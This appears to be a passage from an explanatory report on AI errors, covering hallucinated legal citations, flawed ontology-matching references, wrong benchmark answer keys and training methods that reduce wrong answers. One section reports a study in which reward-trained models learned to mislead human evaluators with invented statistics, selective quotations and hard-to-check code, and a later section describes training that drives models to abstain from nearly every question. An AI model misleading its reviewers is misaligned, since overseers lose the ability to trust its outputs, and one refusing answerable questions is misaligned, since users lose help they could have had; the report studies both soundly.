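Court records can be used to count errors that one person missed and another caught. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, collects court decisions about filings with AI-invented material, mostly citations of cases that don't exist. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that he had found 2,334 such decisions by 23 November 2026. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) notes that most involve people who represent themselves, so the person who should have checked the citation was often not an expert.

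Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to that date. He attributes most of the decline to better models and tools, which is plausible. But the latest figures may still rise, because a decision can come months after the filing and then take more time to reach the database.

Charlotin also told Robert that there aren't that many cases, all things considered. His database can't settle that because, as he explains in *AI Hallucination Cases*, it covers only decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, not all the fake citations in court filings. If neither the judge nor the other side looked up a fake citation, the database doesn't include it. Courts are also more likely to notice a case that doesn't exist than a real one that doesn't support the argument. If models now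 invent fewer cases but miscite more real ones, the database's count would fall faster than the number of errors.

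## Correcting the reference data

All of these error rates depend on knowing which answers are right. In ontology matching, a few experts usually decided that when they compiled the reference data, often years ago. A match missing from the reference may still be correct. The experts may have made a mistake, never considered the pair, or judged it before one of the vocabularies changed. They may also have had a different use in mind. Cheatham and Hitzler point out that matches for searching several databases at once have different requirements from matches for logical reasoning across them.

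People in the field accept that reference data can be wrong. Qiang and colleagues write in *Crowd-OM* that the references in several OAEI tracks are out of date. They think the extra matches proposed by model-based systems look correct, but say experts still need to check them. They also suspect that experts who compile a reference favour their own existing beliefs. Qiang and colleagues report in *OAEI-LLM-T* that discussions with the OAEI community helped persuade them that a "gold standard" can be faulty.

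Qiang and colleagues develop a model-based matcher, so they would benefit if the extra matches counted as correct. In the circular economy track, the organisers traced many extra matches to names that merely shared a word. Experts should therefore check extra matches before anyone adds them to a reference.

### What a careless correction does

Suppose a model proposes 100 matches, the reference holds 90, and 70 appear in both. Experts review the model's 30 extra matches, accept 12 and add them to the reference. If non-experts do the review instead, they accept 24.

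| Reference | Size | Matches in common | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 | 70 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| With the experts' 12 additions | 102 | 82 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| With the non-experts' 24 additions | 114 | 94 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.88 |

If the experts are right and the non-experts accepted the same 12 matches plus 12 wrong ones, the model's true precision is 0.82. The lax review made the model look better than it is and put 12 errors into the reference data, where later users will mistake them for expert judgments.

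Those errors penalise better models. Suppose a second model proposes only the 82 true matches. Its F1 score is 0.89 against the experts' reference, compared with 0.81 for the first model. But it scores 0.84 against the non-experts' reference, compared with 0.88 for the first model, so a team using that reference would choose the worse model.

Even the experts' correction is one-sided, because they checked only the matches the model had added. The 20 matches found only in the reference are also in dispute. If the experts rejected 5 of them, the reference would shrink to 97 matches and recall would rise from 0.80 to 0.85.

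### The 2014 revision of the conference reference

The Conference track had no reference in its first two years, 2006 and 2007. Experts labelled the systems' matches as correct, incorrect or unclear, and discussed the unclear ones at workshops. In 2008 the organisers compiled the reference from three evaluators' opinions and gave every match full confidence. They had dropped the workshops by 2009, then dropped the label "unclear", and had stopped all labelling by hand by 2011. Cheatham and Hitzler, who describe this history, found that the developers never questioned a reference match in their workshop papers from 2006 to 2013.

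The 13 experts Cheatham and Hitzler consulted for the 2014 revision were much less sure. The researchers first collected 757 matches, including every match that any system had proposed in 2013, but the experts declined to judge so many, so the researchers asked only about the 168 disputed reference matches. A majority of the experts upheld 106 of these. They were unanimous on only 9 of the 168 and split 7 to 6 on 40.

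The revised reference gives each match a confidence equal to the share of experts who accepted it. SocialEvent and Social program have 0.69, for example, and Attendee and Delegate have 0.38. Users can treat everything from 0.5 upwards as correct, or they can use the confidence values directly:

F1 = 2 Σ(b × s) / (2 Σ(b × s) + Σ|b − s|)

Here b is the confidence in the reference, s is the system's confidence, and the sums run over all matches. A system that misses the match between SocialEvent and Social program adds 0.69 to the sum of differences. A system that proposes it with full confidence adds 0.31 to that sum and 0.69 to the sum of products. Missing a match that nearly all the experts accept is therefore penalized more heavily than missing one that barely passes.

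With the 0.5 cut-off, all 15 systems in the comparison had higher F1 scores than before. The top five stayed the same, but Cheatham and Hitzler's own system, StringsAuto, which compares only the text of the labels, fell from the middle of the ranking to next to last. The ranking changed more when the confidence values were used directly. The systems LogMap and YAM++ dropped from the top three to the bottom three because they assigned fairly low confidence even to many matches with identical labels.

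Part of the increase in scores was inevitable, because the experts removed only matches that at least one system had missed. The experts also couldn't add missing matches, because they saw only those already in the reference.

Cheatham and Hitzler also had 40 paid online workers review the 168 matches, for $134.40 in total, and concluded that such workers validate a reference about as well as experts. Measured against the experts' majority, the workers had a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.89, but those figures include 141 easy matches that neither group reviewed. The figures imply that the workers accepted about 30 of the 62 matches that the experts had rejected. Many of these were probably close calls for the experts too, so this isn't clear evidence that the workers were incompetent. It does show that overall precision and recall can be high even when workers accept nearly half of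 the matches that experts reject.

### Sixteen disagreements with a model

Researchers at Amazon used a model's disagreements with their reference data to look for mistakes in it. Their paper, *Transforming Expert Knowledge into Scalable Ontology via Large Language Models* (Itoku, Theil and colleagues, 2025), describes 973 pairs of concepts. For each pair, four annotators decided whether the first concept was essential to the second. Verbal communication is essential to mentoring, for instance, but written communication is not. At first the annotators agreed unanimously on only 22% of the pairs. They discussed the rest for about 50 hours and settled on a stricter rule that a concept counts as essential only if it is always necessary, not just usually.

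The researchers then gave language models instructions and examples based on the settled labels. On 324 test pairs, the model disagreed with the annotators 16 times. In 9 of these cases only the model had labelled a concept as required, and in the other 7 only the annotators had. The annotators reviewed all 16 cases alongside the model's reasoning and agreed with the model's label every time. Each review took about a minute, mostly spent reading, compared with about four minutes for each original discussion. Itoku and colleagues conclude that the model had found genuine oversights.

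That may be right. Annotators who chose at random would side with the model in all 16 cases only about once in 65,000 tries. But the result doesn't show whether the model was right or just persuasive. The annotators read an argument for the model's answer, and Itoku and colleagues mention no argument for the original label. In the 7 cases where the model's answer was "not required", its rating was "usually necessary", one step below the cut-off, and a well-written paragraph could easily sway annotators in cases that close.

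In a blind check, the annotators would not have known which answer came from the model, and they would have seen either no reasoning or an argument for each answer. The researchers could also have included some pairs with a known answer and a model-written argument for the wrong one. If the annotators had also accepted those arguments, their agreement on the 16 would be weak evidence.

Nobody re-examined the 308 pairs on which the model and the annotators agreed. The model had learned the task from the annotators' decisions, so it probably shared some of their mistakes. If 5% of those labels were wrong, the reference would contain another 15 errors, about as many as the review corrected.

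### Wrong answer keys in AI benchmarks

Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard tests with an answer key, and auditors have recently found many errors in the keys. One such benchmark is Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult specialist questions. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the exam's biology and chemistry questions had answers that were wrong or misleading according to the published literature. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* notes that the exam's own reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answers fully. The exam's makers later did their own check and put the error rate at 18%, so the measured rate also depends on the auditors' standard.

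The mathematics benchmark FrontierMath had even more errors, although expert mathematicians had written and vetted its problems. In May 2026 the research institute Epoch AI, which publishes the benchmark, announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that people would check them before it published new scores. The June update, described in *The Epoch Brief* (2026), addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Scores rose for all models, but their ranking stayed similar.

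The most detailed audit covers six physics benchmarks. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists examined questions from their own subfields to determine why answers had been marked wrong. Of 308 apparent errors, they attributed 194 to a faulty question or reference answer, 95 to the grading program and only 19 to the model. One grading program gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the reference answer was written as √6P/18, which is the same quantity. One faulty question asked for an energy without specifying a convention that changes the answer by a factor of four.

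These are the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol on the three benchmarks that experts had written:

| Benchmark | Questions before and after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics (part of Humanity's Last Exam) | 202 → 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 → 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| CritPt | 70 → 54 | 32.3% | 87.5% |

The score increase on HLE-Physics is the hardest to interpret. To save time, the physicists reviewed only questions on which every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol was marked wrong, and they removed the 86 they judged faulty. If the model had scored zero on those 86, removing them would by itself raise its score from 47% to 82%. The physicists may well have been right about all 86, but they could not catch questions on which the model's answer matched a wrong answer key, so their review could only raise the score. Ansari and colleagues reply that the model had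 often solved the excluded questions correctly, so the questions were not simply too hard for it.

CMT-Benchmark gives better evidence than CritPt because the physicists examined all 50 questions, whether or not the model had got them right, and kept the same grader. They repaired 29 questions and removed one. For CritPt, they didn't have the official answers and derived their own. The model scored 82.6% against these answers on 56 problems before anyone changed a question, so most of the rise in its score came from the different answers and grading.

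*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports a similar problem in image recognition. On a benchmark of images that models tend to get wrong, correcting the labels raised the score of the best of 103 models from 62.5% to 70.5%. About half of that model's original errors were on images for which the benchmark accepted no correct answer. Selecting items that models fail on also selects items with wrong labels. Disputed matches are selected in the same way, so reference errors are likely to be more common among them than in the reference as a whole.

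Wrong labels can also inflate a score. According to *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), about 10.5% of the labels in RVL-CDIP, a benchmark for classifying scanned documents, are wrong. A model that classified every page correctly would score about 89.5%, but some models score up to 98.8%. If the test pages have the same error rate, a model that scores 98.8% must reproduce nearly nine in ten of the wrong labels. Many test pages have near-duplicates in the training data, which may be how models learn the wrong labels. An auditor who checked only the 1.2% of answers that disagree with the key would miss almost all of these errors.

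### A procedure for adjudication

In adjudication, reviewers decide the cases where the model and the reference, or two reviewers, disagree. The following procedure avoids most of these problems. It uses the example with 100 proposals and 90 reference matches.

1. Collect proposals from several unrelated matching systems. If the team corrects the reference with one system's output, that system gets credit for the overlooked matches it found, while another system's true discoveries still count as errors.
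2. Mix the 30 matches that only the model proposed with the 20 that only the reference contains and a random 25 of the 70 on which they agree. Hide where each match came from, and show competing matches side by side in random order.
3. Have two experts judge the matches separately, using the vocabulary files but not the model's reasoning. They can answer "equivalent", "not equivalent" or "undecided", and they write down the definition or subclass that settled the question.
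4. Give the cases on which they differ to a third expert, who sees both sets of reasons without names. If the files don't settle the match, it stays undecided.
5. Publish the result as a new version with a dated list of changes, and keep the old version.

At five minutes per match, two experts need about 12.5 hours in total for the 75 matches, plus the third expert's time.

The 25 agreed matches give a rough estimate of shared errors. If the experts reject 2 of them, about 6 of the 70 are probably wrong, and the model's precision is 0.76 instead of 0.82. The true share could be anywhere from 1% to 26%, but two rejections would be enough reason to check the other 45. Including agreed matches also stops the reviewers from assuming that every item is doubtful.

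Letting reviewers answer "undecided" keeps forced guesses from being recorded as facts. HLE-Verified, a revision of Humanity's Last Exam, sets a precedent by sorting questions into verified, revised and uncertain, according to *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026). Crowd-OM lets reviewers answer "N/A", but it calculates a reviewer's trust score only once none of those answers remain, which pressures them to guess. A team can instead leave some matches undecided and report precision as a range. If the experts accept 12 of the 30 extra matches, reject 14 and leave 4 undecided, precision is between 0.82 and 0.86.

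Written reasons let a later reviewer reopen a decision without starting again. For example, an expert might reject ConferenceChair because Chair also covers session chairs. If a new version of the vocabulary gives session chairs a separate class, that reason no longer holds. Written reasons also help expose mistakes in the audit itself. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes errors its researchers made while auditing benchmarks, and they publish a log with dates, affected results, and scores before and after each fix.

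The corrections need checking too, especially if a model writes them. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) reports an experiment in which three language models rewrote flawed questions from TruthfulQA, the collection of common misconceptions. The share of questions with at least two flaws fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but an automated checker found new flaws in 56% to 68% of the rewritten questions. Adding a match is simpler than rewriting a question, but a new match can still conflict with matches already in the reference. A logical reasoner can catch some of those conflicts.

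### The case for a fixed reference

A fixed reference keeps results comparable. Cheatham and Hitzler point out that it lets researchers compare a new matcher with older ones without obtaining and running the older ones. If the reference changes, a higher score may reflect a better matcher or only a more lenient reference.

A faulty reference can also rank systems fairly well if its errors affect them all about equally. The best systems kept their places in the conference revision, and the ranking on FrontierMath barely changed. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, the rankings before and after correction had a Kendall's tau of 0.90, so about 95% of model pairs stayed in the same order. Someone who only wants to know which of two very different matchers is better may not need to correct the reference.

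This argument is weaker when systems are close together or when the score itself matters. Successive versions of one leading model family differ by only 0.19 to 0.82 percentage points on RVL-CDIP, far less than the dataset's share of wrong labels. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* cites an audit of a benchmark for turning questions into database queries, in which corrections changed the ranking. A team deciding whether a matcher is safe to use without review also needs to know how often the matcher is wrong, which a ranking doesn't show.

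Fixed references also become less reliable as models learn them. Lushnei and colleagues found no strong evidence that their models had memorised OAEI's public references, but they couldn't rule it out. Land (2026) warns in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* that later benchmarks copy the labels of earlier ones, including the errors. One leading reward model matched 78% of the wrong labels that Land's method detected, compared with 38% for similar models. Land considers this consistent with the model having been trained on the benchmark or tuned too closely to it.

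Maintainers can correct a reference and still keep results comparable. OAEI (2020) lists three variants of the conference reference. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) recommends publishing scores that take an audit into account alongside the original ones. Old results need rescoring after each change, but often only in part. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that Epoch AI found two faulty problems in January 2026 and regraded the stored answers to one. It gave the corrected version of the other to every model that had scored above 10%, and left the remaining results unchanged.

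Rescoring old results is especially easy in ontology matching, because a program can compare a stored list of matches with a new reference in seconds. A team should save every system's matches, not just their scores, so that it can correct the reference whenever it finds errors and recalculate the old results. If the matches behind a published score are lost, that score can be compared only with others calculated on the old reference, which is the main reason to keep the old version available.

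## Training models to give fewer wrong answers

A team with a corrected reference and a record of past errors can also use them to train the model, so that reviewers have fewer errors to catch. The result depends on what the training rewards. Rewarding the model for winning reviewers' approval can make its errors more convincing.

### Rewarding what reviewers approve

Wen and colleagues, in a paper at the 2025 machine-learning conference ICLR, tested this with two small models. One answered questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The wrong answer was the one that had fooled the most earlier readers. The other wrote Python programs, which counted as correct only if they passed every test for the problem. Each problem had 34 tests on average.

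The researchers trained the models with three rewards meant to imitate human reviewers:

- For question answering, a task-specific reward model had learned from people's judgments of similar answers and arguments.
- A general reward model, also for question answering, had learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models.
- In programming, a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests. In a pilot study, evaluators had checked programs with only 2.4 simple tests on average, and this rule agreed with their verdicts almost as well as they agreed with each other.

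Real people then reviewed outputs from before and after the training without knowing which was which. For question answering, 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. For programming, 10 computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes per program and could run it. The researchers paid both groups more for correct judgments and had already dismissed recruits who did badly or carelessly in a practice round.

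| Training reward | False acceptance rate | Share of all judgments that were wrong | Change in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, task-specific | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | +6.0 points |
| Question answering, general | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | +14.3 points |

The models' accuracy barely improved. The false acceptance rates cover only items that a model got wrong both before and after training. Carelessness doesn't explain the increase in these rates, because evaluators used the full three minutes per question for both versions and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds against 540).

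Training also changed the wrong answers. Before training, the question-answering model sometimes argued for one option and then the other, which revealed the error. Afterwards, it argued for only one option and supported it with invented statistics or selective quotations. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to follow, so evaluators had to rely on the few tests they wrote themselves, and its wrong programs could pass all of them. In one case, the trained model's program passed an evaluator's checks but only 26.8% of the full tests, while the untrained model's program, which passed 58.3% of the full tests, failed the evaluator's first test.

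In a comparison run, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct. Accuracy rose, and the false acceptance rate increased much less than when the reward imitated reviewers. For question answering, the reward ignored the models' arguments, which stayed unconvincing, and evaluators often said they were unsure. So the main problem seems to be the imperfect reward, not reinforcement learning itself.

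### Missing passages in the training

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll re-examined the earlier paper's code and found two serious faults in its question-answering experiments. First, the training code cut the passages to fewer than 500 tokens, which left 86% to 88% of the examples without the information needed to answer, according to a check with GPT-4o. Second, the reward models received the question, the two options and the argument, but not the passage.

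The model therefore had little chance to learn the right answers, and the reward model couldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code with the general reward, the model learned to choose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

The researchers then gave both models the full passages, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had it reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment.

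Chandna and colleagues also tested the new model and prompting with the shortened passages and a reward model that had no access to the passages. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the full passages do explain most of the later improvement. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, which was the pattern they had set out to explain. In their summary, they attribute that pattern entirely to the missing information, though this run suggests that the older model or prompting also contributed.

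Wen and colleagues told Chandna and colleagues that they had limited the information intentionally, because real raters don't have time to read a long text. Chandna and colleagues reply that the paper doesn't mention this choice, and that the judges in the earlier study the paper followed had other help in checking the arguments.

In their re-examination, Chandna and colleagues reran only the general question-answering setting and didn't repeat the human study. They found that about a third of the problem descriptions in the programming experiment were also cut short, and that a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code, but they didn't train a corrected version. They don't dispute that rewarding approval creates an incentive to mislead.

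The human measurements remain valid for the models that Wen and colleagues trained. Evaluators who could see the passage accepted many more of the wrong answers, but the increase of 24 percentage points is not a fair estimate of what a properly built RLHF system would do. Nobody has measured whether people find the corrected model's remaining errors, about 28% of its answers, more or less convincing than before. The programming result is less affected, because most of the problems were complete and the reward measured part of what makes a program correct.

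The same faults can affect human ratings of matches. A reviewer who sees only the labels Chair and ConferenceChair lacks the context to judge the match, much like a reward model that never saw the passage. Training a matcher on that reviewer's approvals rewards pairs that look right, whether or not they are. Teams should train only on judgments from people who consulted the vocabulary files.

### Turning mismatches into training examples

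Training on corrected errors avoids the need for a general approval score. In *OAEI-LLM-T*, Qiang and colleagues describe how to turn each mismatch between a model and the reference into a question: is this concept equivalent to that one? The question includes each concept's name, description and relations to other concepts. The model gpt-4o then writes two answers with explanations, one saying yes and the other no, and the type of mismatch determines which is preferred:

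| Mismatch | Pair in the question | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing from the model | The reference's match | Yes | No |
| Missing from the reference | The model's match | No | Yes |
| Too broad, too narrow or false | The reference's match | Yes | No |
| Too broad, too narrow or false | The model's match | No | Yes |
| Related | Either | Decided after a check | Decided after a check |

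For example, if the model matched Chair with SessionChair, it would get two questions. The preferred answers would be that Chair is equivalent to Chairman and that it is not equivalent to SessionChair. ConferenceChair falls in the last row, so someone has to check it first.

A developer can use the examples in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the preferred answers. Preference tuning uses both answers in each example and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. It seems a better fit for near misses, because the training includes the plausible wrong answer along with the right one.

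Leaving the related matches out of the training data is sensible but insufficient. The procedure treats every match missing from the reference as wrong, although some are true matches that the experts overlooked. Training on these would teach the model to reject correct matches that a review would have added to the reference. The procedure also relies on gpt-4o to decide which incorrect matches are merely related, so a misclassified match can enter the training data unchecked. An expert should review both the matches missing from the reference and gpt-4o's classifications before training.

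The explanations need checking too. gpt-4o has to write a justification for whichever answer the prompt requests, and it can give a false reason for a correct "yes". Supervised fine-tuning would then teach the model that false reason.

Qiang and colleagues present the dataset as useful for training but report no scores for a model trained on it, so how much it helps is unknown. They warn that they drew the examples from the complete references, without setting any aside for testing. Anyone who trains a model on the dataset and then reports results on the same OAEI tracks would be testing it on answers from its training data.

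Removing one pair of vocabularies from the training data may not hide its matches, because each conference vocabulary appears in several pairs. If the training data match a concept in Cmt with a concept in a third vocabulary, and match that third concept with one in Conference, a model can infer the match between Cmt and Conference. It is safer to hold out every pair that involves a given vocabulary, or a whole track.

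### Training on invented vocabularies

Reference matches are scarce, so Santos Sousa, Lima and Trojahn (2026), in *Improving LLM-based Ontology Matching with fine-tuning on synthetic data*, had a model invent its own. They reasoned that it is easier to write two vocabularies that fit a given match than to find the match between two existing vocabularies. The steps were:

1. A program generates an empty template for a match in EDOAL, a formal language for describing matches.
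2. Microsoft's Phi-4 fills in plausible concept names.
3. Phi-4 writes two small vocabularies that contain those concepts, along with others that have no counterpart.
4. In a separate set, it writes pairs of vocabularies with nothing in common, which teach the model when not to propose a match.

This produced 6,650 examples, 2,000 of them with no matches. After automatic repairs, 95% were valid EDOAL. Nobody checked whether the invented matches were true. The researchers believed that if training on such noisy data still improved results on real vocabularies, the model must have learned something useful.

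They trained a small model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, and tested it on five OAEI datasets. These are the F1 scores for simple matches, in which one concept corresponds to one other:

| Dataset | Small model, no extra training | Trained on the other four datasets | Trained on synthetic matches | Larger model (Qwen3-14B), no extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
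| Enslaved | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Geolink | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Hydrography | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| Taxon | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Average | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.31 |

Synthetic training helped on every dataset, but it is unclear what the model learned. The untrained small model scored zero on three datasets, which according to Santos Sousa and colleagues means that it failed to produce any matches. Much of the improvement may therefore come from learning to write EDOAL rather than from better judgment about concepts. The Conference result is more informative because the untrained model did produce matches there. Precision rose from 0.25 to 0.50 and recall from 0.12 to 0.25, which suggests some real improvement, though a reviewer would still have to reject about half of the trained model's proposals.

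Complex matches combine several concepts, such as a full name that corresponds to a first name followed by a last name. The model trained on synthetic data scored 0.00 on complex matches in all five datasets because it learned to propose only one-to-one matches. The larger model did better on average on both complex and one-to-one matches without extra training. A team that can afford a larger model should probably try that first.

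The study also shows why the choice of test data matters. In an earlier experiment, the researchers trained the small model on 343 examples from these datasets and tested it on 39 others from the same datasets. It beat untrained models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. But when they trained it on four datasets and tested it on Conference, it scored half as high as the untrained small model. Vocabularies within a dataset resemble each other, so the result on the 39 examples is probably weak evidence of how the model would perform on vocabularies it hasn't seen.

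### Telling a model what an error costs

Some wrong answers remain because the model lacks the knowledge, and in those cases it should decline to answer. Telling the model how its answers will be scored can encourage this without any training. Kalai and colleagues did this with four leading models on the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. For instance, the prompt could say that "I don't know" would earn 75% of the credit for a correct answer, which gives the same incentive as deducting three points for an error.

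They also tried the consistency check mentioned earlier, which withholds an answer when two attempts disagree. The scores below give one point for a correct answer and subtract one for an error, averaged over all the questions:

| Model | Not told about the penalty | Told | Told, with the consistency check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
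| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Telling the models the penalty for wrong answers helped every model, and adding the check helped further. But without the check, the models still scored below zero at the two highest penalties, so an instruction can't fully replace training.

The cost is unanswered questions. The published scores imply the following results for the consistency check when the models were not told about any penalty:

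| Model | Correct | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% |

With GPT-5, the check withheld about four wrong answers for each correct one. The error rate among the answers the model gave fell from 47% to 25%. A reviewer would have far fewer errors to find, but someone would have to answer 44% of the questions from scratch.

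Another result suggests that a model can abstain mostly on questions it would get wrong. GPT-5-mini left 63.2% of the questions unanswered when its prompt contained nothing about scoring. When Kalai and colleagues told it that only correct answers would earn credit and that it should guess, it left 1.5% unanswered. Correct answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, and wrong ones from 20.8% to 76.7%. By abstaining, the model had given up about 6 correct answers per hundred questions and avoided about 56 wrong ones. Abstaining is therefore better if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about a tenth of the credit for a correct one.

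### Training with rewards for abstaining

Developers can use the same scoring in reinforcement learning, with no points for abstaining. The confidence threshold for answering is L/(1 + L), where L is the penalty for an error. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) suggests a penalty of 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis, so a medical model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure.

Such rewards lowered hallucination rates by 19.1% in a 2025 study by Wei and colleagues, cited in *TIAR* (2026). *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested several models and datasets and found that changing the reward for declining to answer directly controls the trade-off between accuracy and fewer hallucinations.

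But a model can also learn to abstain from nearly every question. *KARL* (2026) describes how this happens when a wrong answer scores −1 and an abstention scores 0. Developers often have a model answer the same question several times and compare each attempt's reward with the group's average. Suppose six of eight attempts are wrong and two are abstentions. The average reward is −0.75, so both abstentions score above average, and the model becomes more likely to abstain. If it eventually abstains in all eight attempts, every reward is the same and the model has nothing to learn from, even if it could sometimes have found the answer.

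Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, analyse the problem mathematically. Take a model that has a 90% chance of being right on half of its questions and a 30% chance on the other half, and suppose that an error costs 3 points:

| What the model answers | Average score |
|---|---|
| Everything | −0.6 |
| Nothing | 0 |
| Only the questions it has a 90% chance of getting right | 0.3 |

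The last policy is the best, but training may not reach it. If the same internal setting influences whether the model answers easy and hard questions, the heavy losses on the hard ones make it less likely to answer either kind. As the model stops answering, its average score rises from −0.6 towards 0, so a developer who watches only the score would think the training was working.

Developers normally limit such drift by penalising the model for moving away from its original version. Che and colleagues prove that this safeguard weakens just when it is needed. If P is the probability that the model answers, v is the internal value that determines P, and v₀ is the original value, the pull back towards the original is proportional to

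P(1 − P) × (v − v₀)

The reward's influence on v also contains the factor P(1 − P), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time. Once the model has nearly stopped answering, neither the reward nor the safeguard has much effect.

A common way of scaling rewards within a group of attempts creates another problem. If only one of eight attempts gives an answer and the rest abstain, the scaling turns the reward for that answer into about +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the intended penalty. With a penalty of 4.5 for wrong answers, the model should answer only if it is at least 82% sure, but in this situation training encourages it to answer whenever it is more than 50% sure.

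In an experiment with a model of 1.5 billion parameters, the training made the model stop answering questions that it could still solve within ten steps. In a single run, a larger model collapsed in the same way, then partly recovered much later. Che and colleagues acknowledge that their full proof doesn't cover an ordinary language model, in which the same parameters decide whether to answer and what to say. This collapse is therefore a serious risk, but not a certainty. The simplest precaution is to track the share of questions answered along with the score.

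Several recent methods try to keep models from refusing to answer too often. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which covers models that search for information, first estimates the model's chance of getting each training question right. It gives a higher reward for refusing when that chance is low, and adjusts this reward during training if the model refuses too much or too little. *CalibraRL* (2026), for models that answer from supplied documents, measures confidence by the average probability of the words in an answer, and aims to discourage both wrong answers and unnecessary refusals.

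All these rewards depend on the answer key, and *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a key can omit valid answers. In ontology matching, if the experts overlooked some true matches, a large penalty for wrong answers would teach the model to withhold those matches.

### Reporting confidence instead

Che and colleagues propose to separate answering from abstaining. During training, the model always answers and reports its confidence, c, as a number from 0 to 1. The confidence report earns

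1 − (Y − c)²

where Y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose that an answer has a 70% chance of being right. A report of 0.7 earns 0.79 on average, while a report of 1 earns only 0.70, so the model does best by reporting its actual chance of being right. A calibrated model is one whose reports match its success rate in this way.

The training needs a separate reward for correct answers. Otherwise a model could earn the maximum reward by giving an obviously wrong answer and reporting a confidence of 0.

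The team decides which answers to withhold only after training, when it uses the model. It might require a confidence of 0.9 for matches between disease vocabularies and 0.6 for those between conference vocabularies. Because the model never abstains during training, it can't learn to abstain on every question. In Che and colleagues' experiments, this method improved accuracy and calibration while increasing the share of questions answered.

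*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) trains a model to answer or abstain according to a required confidence level stated in the prompt, because a fixed penalty for wrong answers during training suits only one level of risk. The paper notes that an earlier attempt of this kind failed to produce different behaviour at different targets. If the new method works reliably, users won't need a separate rule to turn confidence scores into decisions. A numerical confidence score may still be more useful for organising a review, because the team can change the cut-off later and send the uncertain matches to experts.

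A matching system also needs to distinguish "these concepts are not equivalent" from "I can't tell". If "no match" can mean either, a reviewer can't know which cases need an expert.

### Errors that look odd and errors that don't

A training method can halve a model's errors and still do little for the people who rely on a review, if the errors it removes are mostly ones the reviewer would have rejected anyway. Suppose a model proposes 850 correct matches and 150 wrong ones. Of the wrong ones, 50 look odd, like Chair and ConferenceFurniture, and 100 are near misses, like Chair and SessionChair. A non-expert reviewer approves 10% of the odd ones, 80% of the near misses and 90% of the correct matches.

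| Training | Wrong before review | Wrong after review | Share of accepted matches that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 150 | 85 | 10.0% |
| Removes the 50 odd matches | 100 | 80 | 9.5% |
| Removes 50 near misses | 100 | 45 | 5.6% |

Each kind of training removes a third of the errors, so the two trained models have the same precision before review. But removing the odd matches hardly changes what the reviewer accepts, since the reviewer would have caught nearly all of them. Removing them also raises the reviewer's false acceptance rate from 57% to 80%, although the reviewer is no less careful.

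Something similar may have happened in the programming experiment. Wen and colleagues report that the trained model made fewer of the common mistakes evaluators looked for, such as reading past the end of a list. Its programs were still wrong about as often, so evaluators had fewer easy ways to spot the wrong ones.

Wen and colleagues tried to detect errors automatically with a probe, a small program that checks a model's internal activity for signs of error. It did little better than chance on the models trained with imitated approval, although a similar probe had detected a deliberately planted flaw in another model almost perfectly.

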